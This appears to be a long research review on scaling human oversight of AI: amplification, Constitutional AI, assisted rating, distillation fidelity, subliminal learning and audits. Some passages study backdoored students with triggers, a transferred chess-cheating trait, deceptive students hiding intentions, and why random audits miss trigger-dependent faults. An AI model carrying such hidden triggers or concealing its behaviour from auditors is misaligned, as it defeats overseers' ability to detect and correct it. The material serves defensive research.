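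They expect the reduction in human labels to carry over to realistic tasks because splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it alone. That is plausible, but the size of the reduction depends on how much easier splitting is. Splitting is easy in permutation powering, where the same two rules cover every permutation and power. But to choose good subquestions about a transit system, H′ would have to learn a lot about construction, travel habits and local politics, which is much of the knowledge the full task requires.

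A developer could further reduce the number of human labels by letting the model replace the person some of the time. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) suggests having the model answer a fixed share of the questions, or answer more often when it is confident. The second version needs a model whose confidence reliably predicts its accuracy.

### Which questions to train on

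The method also fails if X never trains on the subquestions that H asks. Suppose a developer cares only about high powers and trains X on powers 32 to 63. H would ask about powers 16 to 31, but X would answer at random because it had never trained on them. Those answers would be useless to H, so X would never start learning.

Drawing the powers from 2 to 63 with equal probability would help only a little, because just two of those 62 powers, or about 3%, can be answered without X, and more than half belong to the hardest level. Christiano and colleagues instead made all five levels equally common, so a fifth of the training questions could be answered without X. They could do this because they knew in advance which subquestions their program would ask. With a real person and an open-ended task, the developer would have to find out which subquestions come up and add them to the training set.

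H can split the task crudely. In the shortest-path task, H asks X for a good first step from one point towards another. H then gets a second candidate by asking again or picking a random neighbouring point, has X estimate which of the two is closer to the destination, and returns that one. This doesn't divide the problem into smaller versions of itself, and the first answers are poor, but the chosen step is slightly better on average than X's own suggestion, which is enough for X to improve. Christiano and colleagues argue that a team of ten copies that performs only 10% better than a single copy would still provide a useful training signal.

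### Search in place of a person

Expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017, uses the same loop but replaces the person with a search program. AlphaZero does the same, and its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go this way from the rules alone. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on games between strong human players. That network predicted human moves better but played worse than the self-taught one.

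AlphaGo Zero needed no human moves because the rules of Go determine who has won. If the search overrates a move, the resulting losses eventually correct it. The transit system has no such result. What counts as a good answer depends on how the person weighs cost against convenience, and the model can learn this only from the person's decisions. Christiano and colleagues regard this lack of an external objective as the main difference between the two methods. Because of it, amplification can reduce the number of human judgements but cannot eliminate them.

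When the final answers are known, a language model can learn to split questions without human examples. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to write subquestions, using only questions and their answers. The subquestions then serve as privileged information that guides a second model through problems it fails to solve on its own.

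### Summarising a novel in parts

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used people in place of the hand-written program. Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of about 10 to 13 of these summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People taught it at each level by writing summaries for it to imitate or by choosing the better of two it had written. Above the lowest level, they worked from the model's earlier summaries, so they did not have to read the book.

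In this case, assistance made each label cheaper. Wu and colleagues estimate that labels for whole-book summaries would cost more than 50 times as much if people had to read the books. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, since the model could take in about 1,500 words at once and a 100,000-word book is about 67 times as long.

The type of label also affected how much time people needed. People compared two summaries of a passage three times as fast as they wrote one. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries, even though the mixed labels took about a third less time to produce. With half as many labels of each kind, the two approaches did about equally well. Comparisons became the better use of people's time only after the model had learned to write reasonable summaries.

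A model trained on labels from only a small part of the process (each book's first group of passages and the summary that combined them) summarised whole books about as well as one trained at every level. This is probably because every step is a similar task, so a model that learns to summarise a passage also learns most of what it needs to combine summaries. However, training at the higher levels was also difficult, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Higher-level labels might have been more useful with a better training method.

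Two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of it on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5, but on average they were significantly worse than those written by people. Mistakes from the lower levels accumulated in the final summary. Current models can process a whole novel at once, but a person who wants to check their summaries still has to spend time reading it.

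Some of the mistakes came from splitting the text. The model was given only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks the heroine for her hand, and it wrote that he had proposed marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Wu and colleagues also point to themes that build up through small details, such as a slowly growing resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the person who judges the next level never learns about it, and more labels would not help.

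Hubinger raises the same concern for iterated amplification as a whole. A model trained this way will not solve any hard problem that requires a flash of insight no team could assemble from smaller questions. The method has no such limit if trained people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. Wu and colleagues call it an open question which tasks can be split.

### Ten principles instead of thousands of labels

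A person can also write down general principles and let a model apply them to individual cases. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) used this approach to make a chatbot less harmful. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically takes tens of thousands of labels in which people choose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, the researchers replaced those labels with about ten principles and a few worked examples.

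Training had two stages. First, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, rewrote it, and repeated this several times. The original model was trained on the final versions. In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices were used to train a preference model, which predicts which answer would be chosen, and its scores were the reward in reinforcement learning.

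Ten principles can replace so many labels only because the model already knows a great deal about what people consider harmful. Bai and colleagues tested this knowledge by having models choose the better answer in each of 438 pairs. Models that reasoned before choosing came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match them. The principles direct the model to knowledge it acquired from human text, and the count of ten does not include that text.

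People also supplied the helpfulness labels for both the starting chatbot and the final preference model, and crowdworkers wrote many of the provocative prompts. The researchers describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and iterative, so they presumably revised the principles after seeing what earlier versions produced.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to versions trained on human harmlessness labels, partly because the goal had changed. The workers who supplied the earlier labels had rewarded evasive answers, but the instructions for the new test asked workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Written principles make this kind of change easier, because developers can rewrite a sentence instead of collecting the labels again.

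### People judging with a model's help

The methods so far assume that assistance improves a person's judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this with hundreds of paid online raters, who decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The researchers compared the ratings with careful human labels for 1,918 sentences.

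They also built an AI rater that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

People were less accurate than the AI rater overall, but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, far higher than when people rated every sentence. At about 5.5 ratings per sentence, this took roughly 1,540 human ratings instead of the 10,500 needed for the full set.

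The AI rater's mistakes limit how accurate this arrangement can be. The rater must have made about 125 mistakes on the sentences that people never saw, so even perfect human judgement on the 280 sentences they did see would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

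Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI rater's output for the difficult sentences. Of the nine versions of this help, only search results with selected quotations clearly improved average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI rater's verdict, which people didn't see, was right, this version raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people did about as well as without help (64.0% and 61.5%).

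Also showing people the AI rater's verdict and reasoning raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. But people also followed it when it was wrong, and became significantly less accurate than they would have been alone. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor misled them, possibly because they ignored the arguments.

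A gain of four percentage points can save many labels. If raters made their mistakes independently, the majority of five unassisted people would be right 82.8% of the time, and the majority of three people with quotations 82.4%. Three assisted ratings would then be about as accurate as five unassisted ones. Real raters tend to make the same mistakes on difficult sentences, so this estimate is rough.

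The assistance did not obviously save time per rating. People with quotations completed 14.8 ratings an hour, compared with 25.2 for unassisted people in the first round, although that round also included the easier sentences. A test can control for time by giving both groups the same limit, as *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did when it gave people with and without an AI assistant up to ten minutes for each of 12 court cases. However, any requirement a participant had not reached when time ran out counted as satisfied, so an assistant that only speeds up reading could appear to improve legal judgement.

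In Jain and colleagues' study, overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who saw the quotations, two percentage points higher than with unassisted people. Practice may explain part of this gain, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unassisted individuals rated the full set with 82.7% accuracy, up from 75.1%, and combining unassisted people with the AI rater gave 90.3%. The quotations no longer helped these more experienced raters, and showing them the full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than when they worked alone.

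The same assistant can reduce the number of labels needed from beginners but waste experts' time. Jain and colleagues cite a review which found that a person working with AI often does worse than the better of the two would alone. In another study they cite, CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes, outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did not outperform the model alone.

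### Choosing between research proposals

The fact-checking assistant could help because quotations from the web contain evidence that people can check for themselves. An assistant helps less when people must judge which of two plans is more promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share the judgement of experienced AI safety researchers on such questions. A model wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

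Reliable labels took a lot of expert effort. Researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement was 68% among preferences they held with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agent tasks.

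Verdicts this weak can save few expert judgements. Suppose one researcher is right 77% of the time and a model 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Whenever they disagree, the researcher is more likely to be right, so it is best to ignore the model. With two researchers, the model could settle disagreements, which would raise accuracy from 77% to about 81%. Having a third researcher settle them instead would raise it to about 87%.

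The models may be somewhat better than these scores suggest. Claude Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that people in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the models wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. The answers scored as correct are researchers' preferences, so a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right about which project would succeed.

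Models do much better at a related task with measurable results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended machine-learning problems, and the same coding program carried out all their instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best expert attempt with 2.3 times less experimental computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals. The model also saw the result of each experiment in TasteVal before it planned the next, whereas in TASTE it had only the text of the proposals.

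## How faithfully does the student take on the overseer's judgement?

A developer who has paid for a few thousand careful judgements wants a student that will apply the same judgement to millions of new cases. Oversight fidelity is how closely the student's judgements match those the overseer would give, including on inputs that nobody checks. It differs from accuracy, which is how often the judgements are right. Suppose an overseer and a student each judge 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly. They agree on every case if they make the same mistakes, but on only 80% if their mistakes never overlap.

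High agreement does not prove copying either. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out that a model with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if neither learned anything from the other. They therefore compared each student with a second one trained by the same procedure on an unrelated teacher.

### Good scores with low agreement

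In the easiest test, a small network learned to read handwritten digits from a teacher of the same design. With enough pictures, it gave the same answer as its teacher more than 99% of the time. In a much harder test, sorting photographs into 100 classes, a student agreed with a teacher of identical design on about 77% of new pictures. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best agreement was 86%, and students of unrelated teachers often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much.

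The first student could have matched its teacher perfectly, since the teacher's own parameters were a solution. But ordinary training from a random start didn't find that solution. The student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of its training pictures after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues instead started it from a mix of the teacher's final parameters (37.5%) and random ones (62.5%), agreement rose to nearly 100%.

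Copying the teacher more closely sometimes made the student less accurate. When the teacher was a single network, training on extra pictures raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than the teacher. The extra pictures raised both agreement and accuracy when the teacher was an ensemble. On small datasets, however, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students that agreed more with a teacher of the same architecture also gained more from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%.

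Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students disagree with their teachers in a consistent way: they exaggerate how confident or unsure their teachers are. In the image tests, the student was even less confident than the teacher where the teacher was unsure, and in most of the language tests, it was even more confident where the teacher was confident.

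They trace this to gradient descent, which learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. The student repeats this process on what its teacher learned, so the weak patterns fade further, as they did in Mobahi and colleagues' repeated curve fitting. This can make the student more accurate, but it complicates oversight. Jain and colleagues sent people the sentences on which an AI rater was least confident, and a student with distorted confidence would select different sentences.

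### Agreement between language models

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) measured agreement between language-model students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and their teachers. On two kinds of simple arithmetic problem, some small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher 89.1% and 94.5% of the time. Across six mathematics tests, however, students that agreed more with their teachers did not do better. The correlation was negative in two tests and not statistically significant in the other four. Student size affects both agreement and the gain from distillation, so these correlations can't show that disagreeing is useful. Similarity between the student's and teacher's written reasoning didn't predict performance either, but it was measured by overlap in wording, which can be low even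 when both arguments are sound.

Agents show a similar split between results and methods. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter programming agent trained on Claude's recorded work. The student used all the same kinds of action as its teacher, but it shared only about 20% of the teacher's characteristic patterns of tool use in its successful attempts and 19% in its failed ones. Resemblance to the teacher therefore hardly distinguished success from failure.

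A student can also reach almost perfect agreement with the teacher by writing repetitive nonsense. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's probabilities depend on what the student has already written, so a phrase the student keeps repeating becomes easy to predict. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of attempts with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times in its answers to mathematics problems. Sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When the teacher had to continue such a loop, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

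The average divergence between the two models can be low even when the student's answer is useless. The student also learns very little from positions where the models already agree. When Yu and colleagues trained a student on only the 60% of positions with the closest match, its mathematics score rose from 6.9 to 7.2. Training on the 20% with the worst match raised it to 14.6. A useful test of how faithfully the student adopts the overseer's judgement has to compare the two models' judgements of whole answers, on inputs that the student did not write.

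### Mistakes are as easy to learn as skills

The properties that let a student learn a teacher's targets from little data also help it learn the teacher's errors. If a teacher mislabels the same recognisable 10% of pictures every time, those labels form a rule, and a student can learn that rule as quickly as any other. Such consistent errors are the bias in Menon and colleagues' bound.

Even so, distillation often does more good than harm. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of classifiers for particle physics, finds that students inherit some of their teachers' mistakes but that distillation removes many more mistakes than it adds. However, in cases where a student trained without a teacher would have done better than the teacher, distillation pulls the student towards the wrong answers.

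In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student can get closer to its teacher while getting further from the truth. They used a 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, as a measurable stand-in for the truth. They trained an 800-million-parameter teacher on the oracle's answers to 25,000 summarising prompts. A 250-million-parameter student started with the same kind of training and then learned from the teacher's soft labels on 200,000 prompts. The researchers tracked the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle on prompts kept out of training.

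As the student trained for 50 passes on a fixed set of teacher answers, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle first fell and then rose. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student also stops improving against its teacher on new prompts. Tiapkin and colleagues call the effect teacher hacking, by analogy with models that raise their reward without doing the task.

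Several changes reduced or prevented it:

- Fresh answers in every pass, from either the teacher or the student, prevented it altogether.
- Stopping after one to three passes did too.
- For the same number of answers, many prompts with one answer each were better than a fifth as many prompts with five answers each.
- Two or three teacher answers to every prompt, instead of one, also helped.

The developer of a real system has no oracle to compare with, but could track the student's distance to the teacher. In these experiments, that distance fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes when training was healthy and deviated from the line when hacking began. The models are small and old by current standards, and the oracle was itself a language model rather than a human judge.

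### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer might hope to keep a teacher's faults out of the student by removing every example that shows them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a case where this fails, and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told a teacher model in its prompt that it loved a certain animal.
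2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. A copy of the original model, without the prompt about the animal, trained on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. They asked this student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

In one version, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after. Cloud and colleagues had found that a preference passes between copies of the same model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

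They also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. A version with squared error shows the idea. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small parameter changes. Before training, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's by about Jδ. One small training step to reduce this difference changes the student's parameters by

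Δ = η · JᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is then

δ · Δ = η · ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student moves towards the teacher's change, δ, whenever the teacher's outputs reflect δ at all, whatever the inputs are about. If δ came from a small training step on some task, the student's step also makes the student better at that task. If the student and teacher have different starting points, most of the difference in their outputs is unrelated to δ, and the guarantee no longer holds.

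The guarantee covers one small step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher that has moved far from the shared start may pass on a smaller share of its change. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested training over many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same random parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on pictures of random noise. It then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

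The two directions of learning overlapped very little, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive in 78% of steps and accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. This fix requires knowing which trait to remove. A published countermeasure without that requirement, which keeps the student close to the original model early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

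Researchers disagree about how far this applies to language models in practice. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves a model's weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction, W = W₀ + (α/r)BA. A and B are narrow matrices, the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets its size. The wolf preference was strongest at rank 32, weaker at higher and lower ranks, and absent when they trained all the parameters. It also fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they tested without the standard system prompt used in training. But the digit experiment trained a whole network without LoRA, so LoRA can't be necessary in every case.

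In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the prompt about the animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and that training on the numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When they removed that direction from the teacher but kept the prompt, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Preferences also failed to transfer for animals whose direction could not change the original model's preferences. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between models. They likewise found that traits transferred only with low-rank training.

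If a single direction were the whole story, only simple traits could pass. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found more complex ones:

| Trait | What the student trained on | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Replying in French if the prompt has a woman's name | Number sequences | 23.5% | 0.0% for men's names |
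| Cheating in a chess game against a computer | Number sequences | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The best single direction found raised letter counting only to 48.8%. In another test, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary skill that no pretrained model has. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words (soft labels) could then explain 38% of the variation in those outputs, while a student trained only on the words the teacher chose could explain none. Soft labels therefore pass on more of what the teacher has learned, including things nobody meant to pass on. But all of these students used LoRA, so the results don't answer Nief and colleagues' objection.

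The student may also acquire something cruder than a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the student's associations shifted towards cats almost regardless of whether the teacher's preference was for or against them.

A developer's simplest defence is to use a teacher built on a different base model from the student's. Altering the teacher's outputs may also work, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's hidden prompt from its outputs, even when students trained on them show hardly any change. Developers could eventually use this method to check data before training on it.

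### When a student should depart from its overseer

Low fidelity to the overseer's judgement is sometimes desirable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, which stood in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that the strong student will use what it already knows to do better than its supervisor, rather than learn to reproduce the supervisor's errors.

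Charikar and colleagues worked out when this must happen, for tasks where the answer is a number, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). With errors measured as average squared differences,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

The theorem mainly assumes that the student can learn the function that gives the true answers, and that the functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that any average of two of them is also in the set. The student then learns the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels. The lines from that function to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

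Suppose a supervisor grades essays half a point too high in the morning and half a point too low in the afternoon, so her average squared error is 0.25. The student sees only the essays, so it can't reproduce the effect of the time of day. With enough grades it learns the true scores, so its error is zero and its average squared disagreement with her is 0.25. Suppose instead that she grades long essays half a point too high and short ones half a point too low. The student can see length, so it learns to copy her scores exactly and is no more accurate than she is. The student avoids only the errors it cannot represent. The theorem concerns the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the labels as well as it can, so it gives no reason to encourage disagreement for its own sake.

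*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) proves a similar inequality for classification, using KL divergence to measure disagreement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and give realistic probabilities, and that long training is a risk because the strong model eventually fits the supervisor's mistakes. Large models can represent in detail how a particular supervisor goes wrong, so the favourable case with the time of day may be the less common one.

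Whether a student's disagreement with the overseer is a good sign also depends on what the overseer was meant to supply. On a question of fact, the overseer can be mistaken, and the student may improve on its answer. But when the question is how a city should weigh cost against convenience in its transit system, the overseer's considered judgement is the standard, so a student that departs from it is wrong. A developer can't tell from the rate of disagreement alone whether the student has improved on the overseer or made a mistake.

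### What random audits can find

Training that uses fewer human judgements gives each one more influence. If 1,000 judgements lead to a million training targets, each judgement shapes a thousand targets on average, and a misunderstanding in one can reappear wherever a similar case comes up. Once someone notices the problem, correcting one judgement or rewriting one principle and then retraining can also fix a thousand targets.

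Suppose a student's judgement is wrong in a share p of cases, and a person checks n cases at random. The chance that all of them look fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the person needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, that is 299 checks. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the error rate.

| Error rate | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding an error | Time at five minutes each |
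|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many cases the student handles, so a small random sample is enough to detect common errors. Three hundred checks without an error are decent evidence that the error rate is below 1%, whether the student makes a thousand judgements or a billion. But a billion judgements with an error rate of 0.01% still contain 100,000 errors, and 300 random checks would have a 97% chance of finding none of them.

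Errors that depend on a trigger are harder to catch. Suppose a woman's name appears in one prompt in 10,000 and the student then misbehaves 23.5% of the time, the rate at which Dubiński and colleagues' student switched to French. A random audit would need about 127,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once. An auditor who suspected the trigger would need only 12 checks of prompts containing it. Results on ordinary safety tests can even improve while such a fault is present. Song and Zheng describe an attack that used a compromised teacher and prompts containing the trigger. The student learned harmful behaviour that depended on the trigger, but also became better at refusing ordinary harmful requests.

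The sample also has to come from the conditions in which people will use the model. An auditor who tested the student with the wolf preference without its usual system prompt would have seen a rate of 12.9%, close to the original 8.9%, and might have passed it.

All this assumes that the auditor recognises errors. If auditors notice only half of them, detecting a 1% error rate takes 598 checks instead of 299. If the overseer approved a bad transit plan because the assistants' replies left out a cost, the same overseer with the same replies will approve it again in the audit, so more checks won't help. The student has reproduced the overseer's judgement perfectly in that case, including the mistake. Finding the error requires a person with other evidence or a measurable outcome. A second AI model is cheaper than either, but if it is a copy of the model that made the mistake, it may well make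 the same one.

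## How do errors grow when each student helps to build the next teacher?

In iterated amplification, the trained model answers subquestions for the next teacher, so its mistakes can enter the teacher's reasoning and then the next training targets. This is similar to how one wrong token can make the rest of an attempt go wrong, except that these errors pass from one round of training to the next.

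Christiano and colleagues observed errors growing from level to level in permutation powering, where each higher range of powers needs one more level of splitting. At every level, the student was less accurate than the teacher it imitated. That teacher was slightly less accurate than the student one level down, because it needed several correct replies from that student to reach one correct answer.

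These losses did not stop the student from learning the task. It trained on all levels at once, so the targets for high powers improved whenever its answers about low powers did. The researchers also sent subquestions to an average of the student's recent versions instead of the newest one, which seemed to make training more stable. When the replies contradicted each other, the program standing in for the person answered with a question mark instead of a guess. The replies to a person judging a transit plan may not contradict each other so obviously.

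### Six rounds with a 1% error

A simple calculation shows how much these losses could matter. Suppose every answer depends on two subanswers, and each round adds a 1% chance of a new error, from imperfect copying or a slip by the overseer. An answer is right only if both subanswers are right and nothing new goes wrong:

accuracy(new) = 0.99 × accuracy(old)²

Answers in the first round don't rely on help, so they are 99% accurate. Accuracy falls to 0.99³ in the second round and 0.99⁷ in the third. By the sixth round, each answer depends on 63 steps that must all be right, so accuracy is 0.99⁶³, or about 53%.

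Voting can prevent most of this. Suppose three copies of the student answer each subquestion and the teacher uses the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if all three copies share half of their errors, voting can remove at most the other half. The table gives the error rate in each case, assuming in the last column that voting removes every error that isn't shared.

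| Round | One copy per subquestion | Three copies, independent errors | Three copies, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 14.0% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 1.1% | 5.7% |

The vote triples the number of subanswers the student has to write, but that number doesn't triple again at each level, because the student learns to give the result directly.

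For small errors, the general rule is approximately

e(new) = a + b · s · e(old)

where e is the error rate, a is the error that each round adds, b is the number of subanswers that must all be right, and s is the share of errors that every copy makes together. The error levels off if b · s is less than 1, at a / (1 − b · s). With two subanswers and 30% of errors shared, it settles at 2.5%. With two subanswers and half the errors shared, the product is exactly 1, and the error grows by about a percentage point per round. With three subanswers and half the errors shared, each round multiplies the old error by 1.5.

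Christiano and colleagues' program consulted the student between 3 and 10 times per answer. If ten subanswers all had to be right, the copies could share no more than a tenth of their errors. The limit may be looser for real questions, because b counts only the subanswers that would change the final answer if they were wrong. For example, one bad cost estimate among ten considerations might not change the verdict on a transit plan.

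### Reliability amplification

Christiano had already proposed a remedy in 2016, which he called reliability amplification. A plain majority vote works only when answers match exactly, and two good transit plans rarely do. He therefore suggested that three copies of the model discuss a question and each propose an answer. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random from those with the most votes.

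Suppose each of the three copies has a small chance ε of behaving badly. Two bad copies would probably control the result, but this happens only about 3ε² of the time. Exactly one copy is bad about 3ε of the time. If its proposal then wins with probability q, the group fails about 3qε of the time. If the group chooses at random, q = 1/3 and the group is no more reliable than one copy. The method helps if good copies can recognise a bad proposal better than chance. In the rule above, 3q replaces s, so with two subanswers q must be below 1/6.

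Christiano also described several ways this could fail. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies can't recognise each other's answers as good, the error rate stays at 1%. When a task takes many steps, the group may adopt the first step of one copy's plan and be unable to continue if that copy fails later, so the copies need a plan they all understand. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could also sway the vote. Arguing also takes time away from the question, which makes the group less capable. The process improves the model only if amplification adds more capability than the repairs take away, which he considered plausible but uncertain.

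Another objection is that voting relies on failures being rare on every question. On questions where most copies fail, voting makes the model more consistently wrong with each round, as happens when a model trains on its own majority votes.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a good person's values would survive when a model imperfectly imitates a team of imperfect imitations of that person. He argued that this depends on the kind of imperfection. A copy that differed from the person only by being slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, but one that merely seemed human to human judges would offer no guarantee about anything those judges can't detect. He also doubted that good members make a good team, because a large team could carry out a plan that none of its members understood.

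Christiano agreed in the same document that these were real difficulties and that perfect imitation was implausible. He wanted the imperfections to make copies less competent without making them pursue harmful goals, and he hoped that a more capable overseer with insight into the model's internal workings could check this. He had become pessimistic about one form of redundancy, which amounts to training a large collection of models and comparing their predictions, partly because he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly rule a method out. He had become more optimistic about verification and transparency.

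Hubinger also relies on inspection. He notes that the ideal result of iterated amplification, an enormous tree of people consulting each other, assumes perfect imitation, which would take infinite data, model size and training time. In his version, a person assisted by an earlier version of the model checks the student, the new version, for deceptive or dangerous behaviour whenever the training target changes. The overseer is then at least as strong as the teacher the student imitated. But the student may become stronger than that teacher, and a deceptive student might still hide its intentions.

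### Do different models make different mistakes?

These remedies work better when copies fail on different questions. There is little direct evidence about copies of one model in amplification, but several studies have compared different models on multiple-choice tests. Copies of one model probably share more of their errors than different models do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one public collection of results, covering 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In another, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and designs.

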